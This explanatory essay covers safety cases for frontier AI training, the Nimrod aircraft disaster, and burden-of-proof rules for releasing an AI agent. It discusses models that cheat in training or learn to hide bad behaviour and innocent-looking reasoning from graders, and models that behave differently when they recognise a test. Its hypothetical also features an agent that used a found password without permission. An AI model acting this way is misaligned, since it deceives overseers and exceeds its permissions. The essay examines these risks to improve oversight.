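A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release. Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases and says a full one could run to hundreds of pages.

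The argument starts from a claim, such as "No agent in this training run can reach the internet." The writer breaks this into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Here, the smaller claims might be that the agents can connect only to one server and that this server is cut off from the outside. A reader can challenge any step. If OpenAI had written such an argument before the Hugging Face attack, it would have had to state its assumption about the shared server, and someone might have checked it.

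On 28 September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted they could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. By November it said it had introduced them.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures. Developers would attack their own test environments to find weaknesses, store agents' records so that nobody can alter them, and automatically pause a run after a serious alert. The guidelines cover only this type of training, not the use of the finished model inside the company or by the public.

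They also ask developers to penalize models that try to cheat in training. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* explains the danger with a distinction from the oil industry. An evident failure, like a flat tyre, is noticeable in normal use, while a hidden failure, like a flat spare, goes unnoticed until someone needs the part. Training a model against the tests that catch its bad behaviour may teach it to hide the behaviour, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by hiding the model's written reasoning from the automated graders, so that training does not reward the model for making its reasoning look innocent.

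### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

In *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had drawn it up with a team at the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. It was full of errors and missed the main dangers.

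The 30 years of flying were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. The RAF had added mid-air refuelling only in the 1980s, so the earlier flights had not tested it. Fuel leaks had also occurred in the 1970s and 1980s, and people came to accept them as normal. *XV230 Chapter 13*, part of the inquiry's report, adds that managers did not monitor trends in the leaks.

The safety case may have done more harm than having no document, because it gave people another reason to feel safe. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that the safety case also diverted effort from managing real risks. Haddon-Cave suggested calling such documents "risk cases" so that the people writing them would start by looking for danger. He also wanted them to be short and written by the people who run the system.

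AI developers could easily repeat the mistake made with the Nimrod, since the people who write a safety case for a training run usually want the run to continue. One remedy is to give someone else the same access to evidence, have them write the opposing argument, and let them decide whether the first team has answered it. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, now advocate a stricter form that includes explicit checks for biased judgement.

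### One release decision, two burdens of proof

Suppose a company plans to release an AI agent on Friday. In 1,000 trial runs, the agent once used without permission a password it had found in a file. The team adds an instruction that forbids this. On Wednesday an engineer worries that the instruction has not worked, so she repeats the task 50 times. The agent behaves well every time.

Under the first rule, the company releases the agent unless someone shows that it is dangerous. The engineer has one old record and 50 clean runs. If the instruction did nothing and the agent still misuses passwords once in 1,000 runs, she had a 95% chance of seeing no repeat. The clean runs are therefore almost no evidence that the instruction worked, but she hasn't shown that the agent is dangerous, so the rule allows the release. Her manager, who sincerely believes that the team has fixed the problem, releases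 the agent.

Under the second rule, the company releases the agent only if the team shows that the fault occurs less than once in 10,000 runs, a limit set before the trials. By the rule of three, this takes 30,000 runs without a failure. At 5,000 runs a day, the team needs six days and misses the Friday deadline.

| True rate of the fault after the fix | Chance that 50 runs show nothing | Chance that 30,000 runs show nothing | Faults per day if customers run the agent 200,000 times |
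|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | Practically zero | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 5% | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.95% | 74% | 2 |

Under the second rule, the company would almost certainly catch a useless fix. But even if the fix worked very well and cut the rate to 1 in 100,000, there would still be a 26% chance that a stray fault delays an acceptable product. The engineer, the manager and the evidence on Wednesday are the same under both rules, which differ only in what the company does when the evidence is inconclusive.

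Which rule is better depends on the stakes. If q is the chance that the fix failed, H is the harm from releasing a faulty agent and D is the cost of the delay, waiting is worthwhile when

q × H > D

If a six-day delay costs $3 million and a faulty release would cost $60 million, the company should wait whenever q is above 5%. The engineer doesn't have to show that the agent is probably dangerous. If the possible harm is much larger or irreversible, even a very small doubt justifies waiting. The first rule is more sensible when the harm is a few badly worded emails.

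The second rule has limits too. The 30,000 runs count as evidence only if the agent behaves the same way in the trial as in use, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. A company also can't run 30,000 trials of a catastrophe, so for the worst risks it has to rely on an argument like a safety case. Unless it states how much risk it will accept, it has no standard for judging whether the evidence is enough.

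Other industries state such limits. An engineer writing for MIRI reports that well-run American oil companies routinely accept about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from any single source, and that NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing a crew on a mission. Operators of a very hazardous plant do not start it unless they can show the required level of safety. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published a comparable estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions.
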